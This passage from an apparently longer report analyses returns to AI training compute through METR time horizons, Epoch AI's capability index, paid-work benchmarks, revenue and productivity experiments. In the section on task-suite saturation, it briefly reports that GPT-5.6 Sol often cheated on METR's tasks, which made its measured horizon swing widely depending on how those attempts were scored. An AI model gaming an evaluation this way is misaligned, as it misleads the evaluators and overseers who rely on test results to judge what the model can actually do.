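The experiment also contradicts the assumption of independent errors. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To test whether the model's own mistakes were responsible, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when the record contained more of them. They call this effect self-conditioning and found it in very large models too. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun.

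Thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also add far more numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, exceeded 100. Among leading models of 2025, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps in a single turn and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432, both with the right total at least 80% of the time. By the formula, these lengths correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95%, so the two models would score the same on a test of single additions.

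This is a narrow task, and an ordinary computer program does it without errors. Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Their measure also does not count the ability to notice and repair a mistake, which people do constantly. A model with 99% step accuracy that catches nine out of ten of its errors would last about 693 steps instead of 69. Self-conditioning makes real horizons shorter than the formula predicts, and self-correction makes them longer.

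### The same gain against compute

Sinha and colleagues suggest that continued spending on compute might be worth the cost because small gains in accuracy compound. The two formulas can be combined to check this. For small errors, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so the horizon is proportional to 1/error. If error falls as compute to the power −0.155, the horizon rises as compute to the power 0.155. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.155, or about 1.4. The table starts from a model with 99% step accuracy.

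| Training compute | Step accuracy | Step error | Success on a 100-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.00% | 1.00% | 37% | 69 |
| 10 | 99.30% | 0.70% | 50% | 99 |
| 100 | 99.51% | 0.49% | 61% | 141 |
| 1,000 | 99.66% | 0.34% | 71% | 202 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.88% | 0.12% | 89% | 590 |

Step accuracy looks flat, while success on the fixed task climbs fairly quickly before nearing its ceiling. Task length grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute and has no ceiling, but a million times the compute increases it less than ninefold. Taking the reciprocal of an error rate removes the ceiling but doesn't change the size of the exponent, so returns to compute diminish on both scales.

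The growth that looks explosive in this literature is measured over time, while developers were also multiplying their compute. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as it does for the large developer in the 2025 paper, the horizon in the table doubles about every 20 months. The horizon then grows exponentially over time, even though each doubling takes 88 times as much effective compute as the one before.

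### The horizons that METR measured

Measured horizons have doubled much faster than every 20 months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. They had models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The best models then available, such as OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

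Growth then sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. This estimate predates a correction METR made in March. MIT Technology Review gives a doubling time of four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

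Fogelson and colleagues used METR's older seven-month trend to show how a developer's lead can shrink in success rate while growing in task length. They compared a frontier developer with a meek one that started level in March 2023 and has gained only from shared progress in hardware and algorithms. With the constants in their published code, the frontier model's lead in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026, when its horizon is about six hours longer. By the start of 2030, the lead in success rate has shrunk to 13 points, while the lead in horizon has grown to more than 300 hours. They call these curves stylised estimates, not forecasts.

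In METR's data, success falls with task length more slowly than the formula for independent errors predicts. At a constant error rate, the length at which a model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon) should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1, times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR reported a ratio of about five. On tasks five times as long as the 50% horizon, a constant error rate would give a success rate of 3%, while a curve with METR's ratio gives 20%.

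One reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a constant error rate per step would have had mixed results on nearly all of them.

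Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that compiles these figures, calls the 80% horizon a more useful guide than the 50% horizon to how much work a person can hand over without review. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If the curve with a fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons held up to 99%, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

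### Compute, algorithms and the passage of time

To find out how much of this growth comes from compute, researchers have to hold the algorithms constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Training methods barely differ within each family, so most of the difference in performance comes from compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores.

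The elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute was about 0.454. Ten times the compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. This elasticity is about three times the 0.155 from the simple derivation, but it is still below 1, so returns diminish. The fitted lines also bend slightly at the top, so the elasticity may fall as models grow.

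Nobody has established why the measured figure is so much higher. Larger models may catch more of their own mistakes, which the derivation rules out. The time a task takes a human may also be a poor proxy for its difficulty to a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If the Llama and Qwen models' horizons were in this easier range, their elasticity would overstate how much additional compute lengthens horizons beyond it.

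Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest of the growth to better algorithms, which they estimate increased effective compute by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. They subtracted the contribution of compute from the total, so the estimate also includes any gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time. Those gains can be large, as the jump from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 shows.

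Compute also contributes to better algorithms, because developers find them partly by running experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency at OpenAI grows 0.95% for every 1% more experimental compute. Including this effect raises the elasticity to 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89, so tenfold research compute lengthens tasks nearly eightfold. At OpenAI, total research compute and the time horizon did grow at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. Returns on this measure are therefore poor for a single training run with fixed methods, but close to constant if a forecaster also credits compute with all the improvements that researchers discovered by using it.

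The second way of counting assumes that compute, not researchers' ideas or labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. Including staff in the calculation changes the projections only a little, but evidence from inside Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the assumption. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data for more than two months and concluded that its models were improving nearly twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

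If compute does set the pace, a slowdown in spending would delay progress. Under the Whitfill model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, models would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extension of the trend would suggest. They would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than the trend suggests. If the elasticity is also falling, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

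### Where the task suite runs out

The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but in practice it reaches one, as a percentage score does, once the best models can do almost all the test tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported in its coverage of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR warns that its measurements beyond that length are unreliable. METR (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February 2026.

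The 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on how attempts in which the model cheated are scored, and it cheated often. METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate at least 24-fold, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress at a doubling time of four months.

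In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but did worse where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

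Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a test suite. The horizon may therefore be rising fastest on the kind of work that METR has been able to measure. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam compared extensions of METR's trend with usage data that OpenAI had published about its own staff. He found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80% success on real work inside the company grew far more slowly from June to October than those extensions had implied. METR has long warned of such a gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human testers know as little about the background as a new hire would.

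### What a task twice as long is worth

Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has an obvious value in money, because employers pay people for their time. Sinha and colleagues count this in the measure's favour, but it also supports an objection to the measure. If an hour of work costs $60, a model that replaces two hours saves $120 and one that replaces four hours saves $240. At a constant wage, then, value rises no faster than the horizon. If the horizon doubles only when training compute rises 4.6-fold, value per unit of compute falls.

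The spending can still be profitable. Suppose the value of the earlier invented model, which costs $1 million and is worth $10 million, rises in proportion to the horizon. With an elasticity of 0.155, profit is highest at a spend of about $1.7 million. With 0.454, the best spend is about $16 million. With 0.89, it exceeds $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so something other than this curve would limit spending. The constant-wage objection is strong for a single training run with fixed methods, but it is weak when a research programme also uses compute to develop better methods.

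The assumption of a constant value per hour may be wrong, because delegating work takes time. Suppose a manager needs 30 minutes to explain a task and check the result, whatever its length. Handing over a one-hour task saves 30 minutes and handing over a two-hour task saves 90, so doubling the length triples the saving. This extra gain shrinks as tasks get longer, and going from eight hours to 16 multiplies the saving by only 2.07. If longer work takes longer to check, the extra gain shrinks sooner.

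The effect is larger when a job can't be divided. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could share them. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A model that can work for an hour may save little on such a job if it takes eight hours, because a person still has to follow all of it. A model that can finish the job has a horizon eight times as long, but it could be worth much more than eight times as much to the employer because it frees that person for the day.

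## General capability and the number of tasks a model can do

In the 2020 forecasts, the whole cost of a training run was assigned to a single task. That suited an ImageNet classifier, which only sorts photographs. A company that also wanted translation had to pay for a second network, so Thompson and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each of their five application areas. Developers could adapt an image network to new pictures, as in the bakery example, but each adaptation needed its own data and engineers.

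People can give a large language model a new task by describing it in words. The same network can draft a contract, find a fault in a program and translate a letter. Its developer can spread the training cost over many tasks as well as many customers, so an improvement too expensive for any single task may be affordable when a thousand tasks benefit from it.

Researchers measure the breadth of a model's abilities in two ways. One is general capability, a single underlying scale that they infer from results on many tests. The other is task coverage, the number or share of kinds of work that a model does well enough for people to use it. A large gain in general capability may add few tasks to a model's coverage, while a small gain may add hundreds.

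### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a widely cited scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. They wanted to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. Most older models score near zero on a test hard enough for GPT-5, and GPT-5 gets nearly full marks on one easy enough for them. But many models in between have been evaluated on both kinds of test, so their results can link the harder tests to the easier ones.

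Ho and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 98.2% at four units above, and 99.3% at five. A one-unit gain therefore adds 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and about one point near the top. The capability scale has no ceiling, but harder tests are needed to keep distinguishing the best models.

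The dataset contains 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It excludes models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. A program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted scores closest to the real ones. The program did not use release dates or compute, so any relationship between capability and compute is a finding rather than an assumption.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The public index rescales these numbers so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one original unit equals about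 24 index points.

Epoch AI put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The best score rose unevenly. Epoch AI finds a gain of 6 points a year among models without built-in reasoning, and 14 points a year among reasoning models since they first appeared in September 2024. A later edition of the scores puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.

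A single number also doesn't show what each model is especially good or bad at. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index also leaves out speed and price, which matter to buyers. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning.

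### What ten times the compute adds

To relate capability to training compute F, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line against its natural logarithm:

C_m = k · ln(F) + b

They estimated k by comparing models within a family, as Whitfill and colleagues had done for time horizons. They used three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or roughly 9 index points. Values of k for the three generations ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, or 7 to 11 points for the same increase in compute.

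Epoch AI's current scores suggest a wider range. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about ten times the compute. The smaller model scores 98.4 and the larger one 113.6, a difference of 15 points. In the Llama 3.1 generation, going from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters took nearly six times the compute and added only 3.5 points, or less than 5 points per tenfold increase. Ten points per tenfold increase is a reasonable round figure, but anything from 5 to 15 is possible.

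Scores on single tests can also rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at least in the middle of their range. Denain (2025) reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rise about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute once models pass 10²⁴ FLOP. The gain was about 17 points on a set of hard mathematics problems, with much more scatter. The models differ in age, so some of these gains come from better algorithms.

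General capability therefore shows diminishing returns to compute. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, the 41-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 13,000 times the compute with 2023 methods. Developers needed a smaller increase because algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, or 7 index points, though their results range from 0.1 to 0.5 units.

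Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. On WinoGrande, where the slope is 1, a gain of 0.39 units multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5. When errors are rare, the error rate then falls as compute to the power −0.168, close to the −0.155 derived earlier from loss. The logarithm of METR's time horizon also rises roughly in a straight line with the index. For the same models, the exponential of the index would follow a power law in compute. Neither the index nor its exponential shows how much a point is worth in dollars. Ten more points could be worth billions or nothing, depending on which additional tasks they enable a model to do.

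### From index points to tasks

An invented example shows how a higher index score might increase the number of tasks a model can do. Suppose each kind of task has a threshold on the index, and a model is good enough to use for that task once it reaches the threshold. The thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie between 140 and 160. Each ten-point gain requires ten times as much compute.

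| Index | Compute | Task coverage | Growth in coverage since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 0.13% | |
| 130 | 10 | 2.3% | 17 times |
| 140 | 100 | 15.9% | 7 times |
| 150 | 1,000 | 50% | 3.1 times |
| 160 | 10,000 | 84% | 1.7 times |

Coverage grows more than tenfold only during the first tenfold increase in compute. It grows faster than compute until the index reaches about 131, when the model can do fewer than 3% of the tasks. After that, average coverage per unit of compute falls.

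The last two steps nevertheless add the most tasks, each 34% of the total. If all the tasks together are worth $100 billion and the model at 120 costs $1 million, moving from 150 to 160 costs an extra $9 billion and adds about $34 billion. The next step, to 170, would cost an extra $90 billion and add less than $14 billion. A developer that could collect the full value would stop near 160, long after returns per dollar had begun to fall.

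The result depends on how many points added compute yields. If ten times the compute adds 15 points, as in Llama 2, coverage grows faster than compute until the index reaches about 140 and the model does 16% of the tasks. If it adds only 5 points, coverage grows more slowly than compute throughout the table.

The example also treats all tasks as equally valuable. Suppose instead that a task's value triples with every ten points on its threshold, because harder work pays better. The total value of the tasks the model can do then multiplies by about 47, 18, 7.6 and 3.4 over the four steps, so it grows faster than cost on the first two. If most of the money is in easy tasks, returns fall sooner.

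The list of tasks can also grow. A shop might have a model read every customer complaint, a job it would never have paid a person to do. Such work can keep average returns from falling only if the total value of usable tasks grows at least tenfold for every ten points, indefinitely.

### Two samples of paid work

To measure what share of paid work models can do, researchers have to collect real tasks and decide what counts as success. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of national output, then chose the occupations in each that have the highest total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as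 legal documents and sales forecasts.

The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. OpenAI's own models improved roughly linearly over time.

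The share of tasks a model can do depends heavily on the quality required. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. When other experts reviewed the ones it had lost, they rated about 29% of these deliverables as bad or worse. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases and found most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. If these ratings are right, GPT-5's coverage rises from 39% when the client wants expert quality to about 80% when the client will accept serviceable work.

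Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the models would save. A professional takes 404 minutes on the average task, at a cost of $361 in median wages. Checking a model's attempt takes 109 minutes and costs $86. If the professional tries the model once and redoes the work whenever the result is not good enough, the expected cost is

model cost + review cost + (1 − w) · human cost

where w is the model's win rate. The table applies this formula to the paper's averages.

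| Model | Win rate | Cost of running the model | Cost with review and redoing | Saving per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $54 |

GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the professional if review is not counted. Once the cost of reviewing its output and redoing inadequate work is included, using it makes the work only 1.18 times cheaper. Using GPT-4o raises the total cost, because a model has to win about 24% of the time before the labour it saves covers the cost of checking. Above that threshold, the saving rises in proportion to the win rate. Even a perfect model could make the work only about four times cheaper unless checking also became faster. The calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing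 deliverables as catastrophic.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave a far lower figure at about the same time. It used 240 complete projects, including architectural plans, video games, animations and product designs, most of them bought from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost about $630. Evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

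The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This is about half its completion rate by number of projects, as one would expect if the easier projects also paid less.

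Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the work tested. GDPval tasks are self-contained, with instructions that spell out what the client wants. When OpenAI's researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The freelance projects depend more on design, sound and moving images, and agents often could not check such work for mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues also left out some work that might have suited the agents better, such as back-end programming, because their evaluators could not easily judge it on screen.

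Length may also explain some of the gap, since the average freelance project takes about four times as long as the average GDPval task. If a project consisted of four independent parts, each with a 47.6% chance of passing, the whole would pass 5% of the time, or 2.4% with five parts. Real projects are not chains of GDPval tasks, but the calculation shows that a model can be useful for much of a job and still rarely finish it alone. Forecasters should give more weight to GDPval when estimating how much help people will buy, and to the Remote Labor Index when estimating how many projects they will hand over entirely.

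These scores date from 2025, when the best models scored about 150 on Epoch AI's index, 17 points below GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence that current models would also score low. If the thresholds of freelance projects had the same spread as in the invented example, and a score of 150 gave 2.5% coverage, then a score of 167 would give about 40%. If the spread were twice as large, it would give about 13%.

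Models have also become faster, which coverage does not measure. OpenAI reports that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. By these company figures, coverage rose modestly, but the time per task fell by almost half.

### Revenue for each index point

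The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to replace programmers at the leading AI companies. In August 2026, it used revenue as one of its guides and reported that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index.

Anthropic's record fits this rule well. Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. That rise of 43 points in just under three years should have multiplied revenue by about 9.6 a year, and the AI Futures Project says that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. OpenAI's record fits less well. Its best score rose from 142.7 to 155.1 during 2025, which should have multiplied revenue by 6.7, but by its own figures revenue only slightly more than tripled that year.

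Two companies are too few to establish such a rule, especially since capability and revenue both rose over time. Firms were also learning to use the models and developers were building sales teams, which would have raised revenue even if the index had not changed. The AI Futures Project itself warns that the rule leaves out profit margins and the share of compute used to serve customers, and that revenue might not be an exponential function of the index. It expects revenue growth to slow, and its forecast uses a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, that rate means revenue rises tenfold for every 18 to 21 points.

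Even under the original rule, revenue grows more slowly than compute when methods stay the same. If ten times the compute adds ten points, revenue multiplies by 10^(10/15), or 4.6, an elasticity of two-thirds. In the earlier invented example, where a $1 million model was worth $10 million, the best spend at this elasticity was about $300 million. With the slower growth in the group's forecast, the elasticity falls to about a half, and the best spend to about $25 million. Revenue would grow as fast as compute only if each tenfold increase in compute added 15 points. Developers can do better than this over time because better algorithms also raise the index.

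A constant multiple also cannot continue for long on a fixed list of equally valuable tasks. In the example, a model at 140 can do 16% of the tasks, and multiplying that share by 4.6 twice would give more than 300%. For the multiple to stay constant, developers would have to charge more for harder tasks, sell more of each task, or find work that nobody paid for before. The AI Futures Project's figure therefore includes an assumption about demand that cannot be tested with the index.

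### When developers train for the test

AI laboratories know which tests buyers and journalists look at, and they can train their models on similar problems. A model may then meet the threshold on the tested tasks while doing much worse on other work. Ho and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding systems that developers had heavily tuned for a single benchmark, but the problem remains because a developer can train for many benchmarks at once.

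For task coverage, the harm from training for a test depends on what the test contains. If a laboratory trains a model to write sales forecasts because GDPval includes them, customers who need them still benefit. But that doesn't mean the model does equally well on work outside the sample. The 220 published GDPval tasks draw on 208 of the 1,470 job tasks that the US government lists for the chosen occupations, or 14%. If a model passed 60% of the work in that sample and only 20% of the rest, its true coverage would be about 26%, less than half the published score.

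Some tests are easier to practise for than others. OpenAI published the instructions and reference files for its 220 tasks, so any developer can practise on them. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their 240 projects private, so developers can't practise on those projects, but they can still practise on similar freelance work.

Training for the test distorts the rise over time from 125.8 to 167 more than it distorts the estimated gain of roughly ten points from ten times the compute. A laboratory that adds test-like problems to its data each year will raise its scores faster than its models' usefulness. But within one generation of Llama models, every size had the same training data, so small models could benefit from such problems as well as large ones.

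## What workers gain from models trained with more compute

Workers who use a model for part of a job may finish sooner, do better work, or both. The gain depends on the person as well as the model, so tests of models working alone cannot measure it. Economists measure it as productivity, the amount of work of a given quality that someone completes in an hour. The worker's wage is a rough measure of the value of each hour saved, as it is with a longer time horizon.

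Most productivity studies compare people who have an AI tool with people who have none. A compute-cost forecast requires comparing people who have a smaller model with people who have a larger one. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, has run two experiments of this kind. Merali registered both plans publicly in advance, which leaves less room to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

### Translators with 13 different models

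For the earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They did the first text without help, to measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each translator one of 13 language models or no model. Three experienced professionals graded every translation. The translators earned $10 for the set and another $2 for each text that scored at least 6 out of 7.

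Translating a text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it. Among translators who had a model, a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by $0.19, or 16.1% of the average (95% interval about 4% to 29%). The time saving was smaller, about 9%, when Merali used the logarithm of time, which gives very slow translations less weight.

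At the 12.3% rate, the 70-fold increase in compute from one numbered GPT model to the next would save 22.7% of a translator's time. Ord's exponent implies that the same increase would reduce loss by 19%, so in this case, at least, the worker's gain is about as modest as the technical gain.

Slower translators saved much more time than faster ones. Those who were slower than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute. The faster half saved 4.9%, which is too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. An agency that employs only fast translators might therefore gain almost nothing from a model trained with more compute.

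### Consultants, analysts and managers

Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), moved the experiment to office work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as correcting a report on investing in Greece or evaluating contracts with suppliers. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants again had one of 13 models or none. They earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work that experts graded 5 or more out of 7.

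Workers took 6.3% less time on tasks when the model had been trained with ten times the compute, but the evidence is weak. If compute made no difference, chance would still produce an effect at least this large in about three experiments out of ten. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% less time to 6% more. Analysts and managers were faster with models trained with more compute and consultants were slower, but none of these results is statistically significant.

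Merali is on firmer ground with progress over time. Each year of newer models cut task time by 8%, a result that chance would produce only about 4% of the time. To find out how much of this came from compute, Merali noted that the training compute of the models had grown about sixfold a year. At 6.3% for each tenfold increase, that growth saves 4.8% a year. The total on the same logarithmic scale is 8.3%, so compute accounts for 58% of the gain, and Merali attributes the other 42% to better algorithms. (The abstract gives 56% and 44%.)

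The split between compute and algorithms is less reliable than it looks, both because the compute estimate is weak and because the two estimates cover different groups of people. Merali included people without AI when estimating the yearly trend, treating them as if they had a model from November 2022, but the compute estimate covers only people with AI. The yearly trend therefore includes some of the benefit of having any model at all, and subtracting the compute effect leaves that benefit in the share credited to algorithms.

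The headline benefit of having a model needs a similar correction. Merali reports that AI raised base pay per minute by 81% from $0.69, but that starting figure is the regression's estimate for a single reference task. Compared with the control group's plain average of $0.98, the rise was 50%. Merali uses the 81% to forecast that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. With 50% instead, the same formula gives about 14.5%.

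AI helped much less with tasks that required other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Total pay rose by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and by $1.58 on analysis and writing. The models could exchange only text, so participants had to operate the software themselves. It is less clear that progress in models saves less time on these tasks. The yearly time saving was 4.8% on them and 10.7% on the others, but 9.6% and 10.5% after Merali controls for participants' backgrounds. Agents in 2026 can operate the software directly, so the gap in pay is probably the most dated of these results.

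### Better answers that workers did not pass on

Merali also had experts grade what the models wrote on their own for the analysis and writing tasks. A tenfold increase in training compute raised the models' grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.52, and people with a model averaged 4.34, but the grades of people with a model did not rise with the model's training compute.

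People improved the drafts of the weaker models, whose own answers scored between 3.3 and 3.7, but with the strongest models they handed in work roughly one to two points worse than the model's own answer. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work close to their own level, and that they stop once the result seems good enough. The second explanation is a little odd, since a grade of 5 doubled the fee and the best models' unedited answers would usually have earned that grade. Perhaps participants could not tell that the model's version was better, or gave the model only part of the task.

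The translators produced better work with larger models, so people do not always limit quality. They also rated their familiarity with AI tools higher than the office workers did, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.62. A translator can paste in the whole text and get back a complete draft, which may leave fewer chances to lose the model's improvements.

On the office tasks, the models' own answers improved steadily with more training compute, but the work of people using those models did not. A forecaster's estimate of the returns to compute would therefore depend on which of the two was graded. If employers let models finish such tasks without a person, customers would receive the models' better answers.

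Both experiments used short tasks (ten minutes for the translators, 20 minutes to an hour for the office workers), and all the models predate 2026. The results apply mainly to people who consult a chatbot during an ordinary task, and provide little evidence about people who give an agent a day's work and check the result.

### How many workers a larger model needs

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a training run instead of $100 million. The larger model saves 6.3% of working time, which is worth $3.15 per hour of assisted work if an hour of work costs $50. The developer recovers the extra $900 million once the model has assisted with about 286 million hours of work, or a year's work for about 143,000 full-time employees. This assumes that the developer collects the whole saving and that running the model costs nothing.

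Each further tenfold increase in compute saves the same 6.3% but costs ten times as much, so it needs ten times as many workers to cover that cost. The table also shows the results using the translators' 12.3% instead of 6.3%, and the results if the developer collects only a tenth of the 6.3% saving because customers keep the rest.

| Training cost rises from | Workers needed at 6.3% | Workers needed at 12.3% | Workers needed at 6.3% if the developer collects a tenth |
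|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 143,000 | 73,000 | 1.4 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 1.4 million | 730,000 | 14 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 14 million | 7.3 million | 143 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 143 million | 73 million | 1.4 billion |

About 160 million people work in the United States, many of them in jobs where a chatbot is little help. Based on the 6.3% figure, a developer could justify a $10 billion model if a small part of the office workforce used it, but would need nearly everyone to use the trillion-dollar model. The table slightly overstates the savings, because each one applies to hours that the previous model has already shortened.

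When gains are logarithmic like this, the best amount to spend is a fixed share of the wages of the people who use the model. If each tenfold increase saves 6.3% of a wage bill W, the last dollar of compute saves exactly one dollar when

spending = 0.063 · W / ln(10) ≈ 0.027 · W

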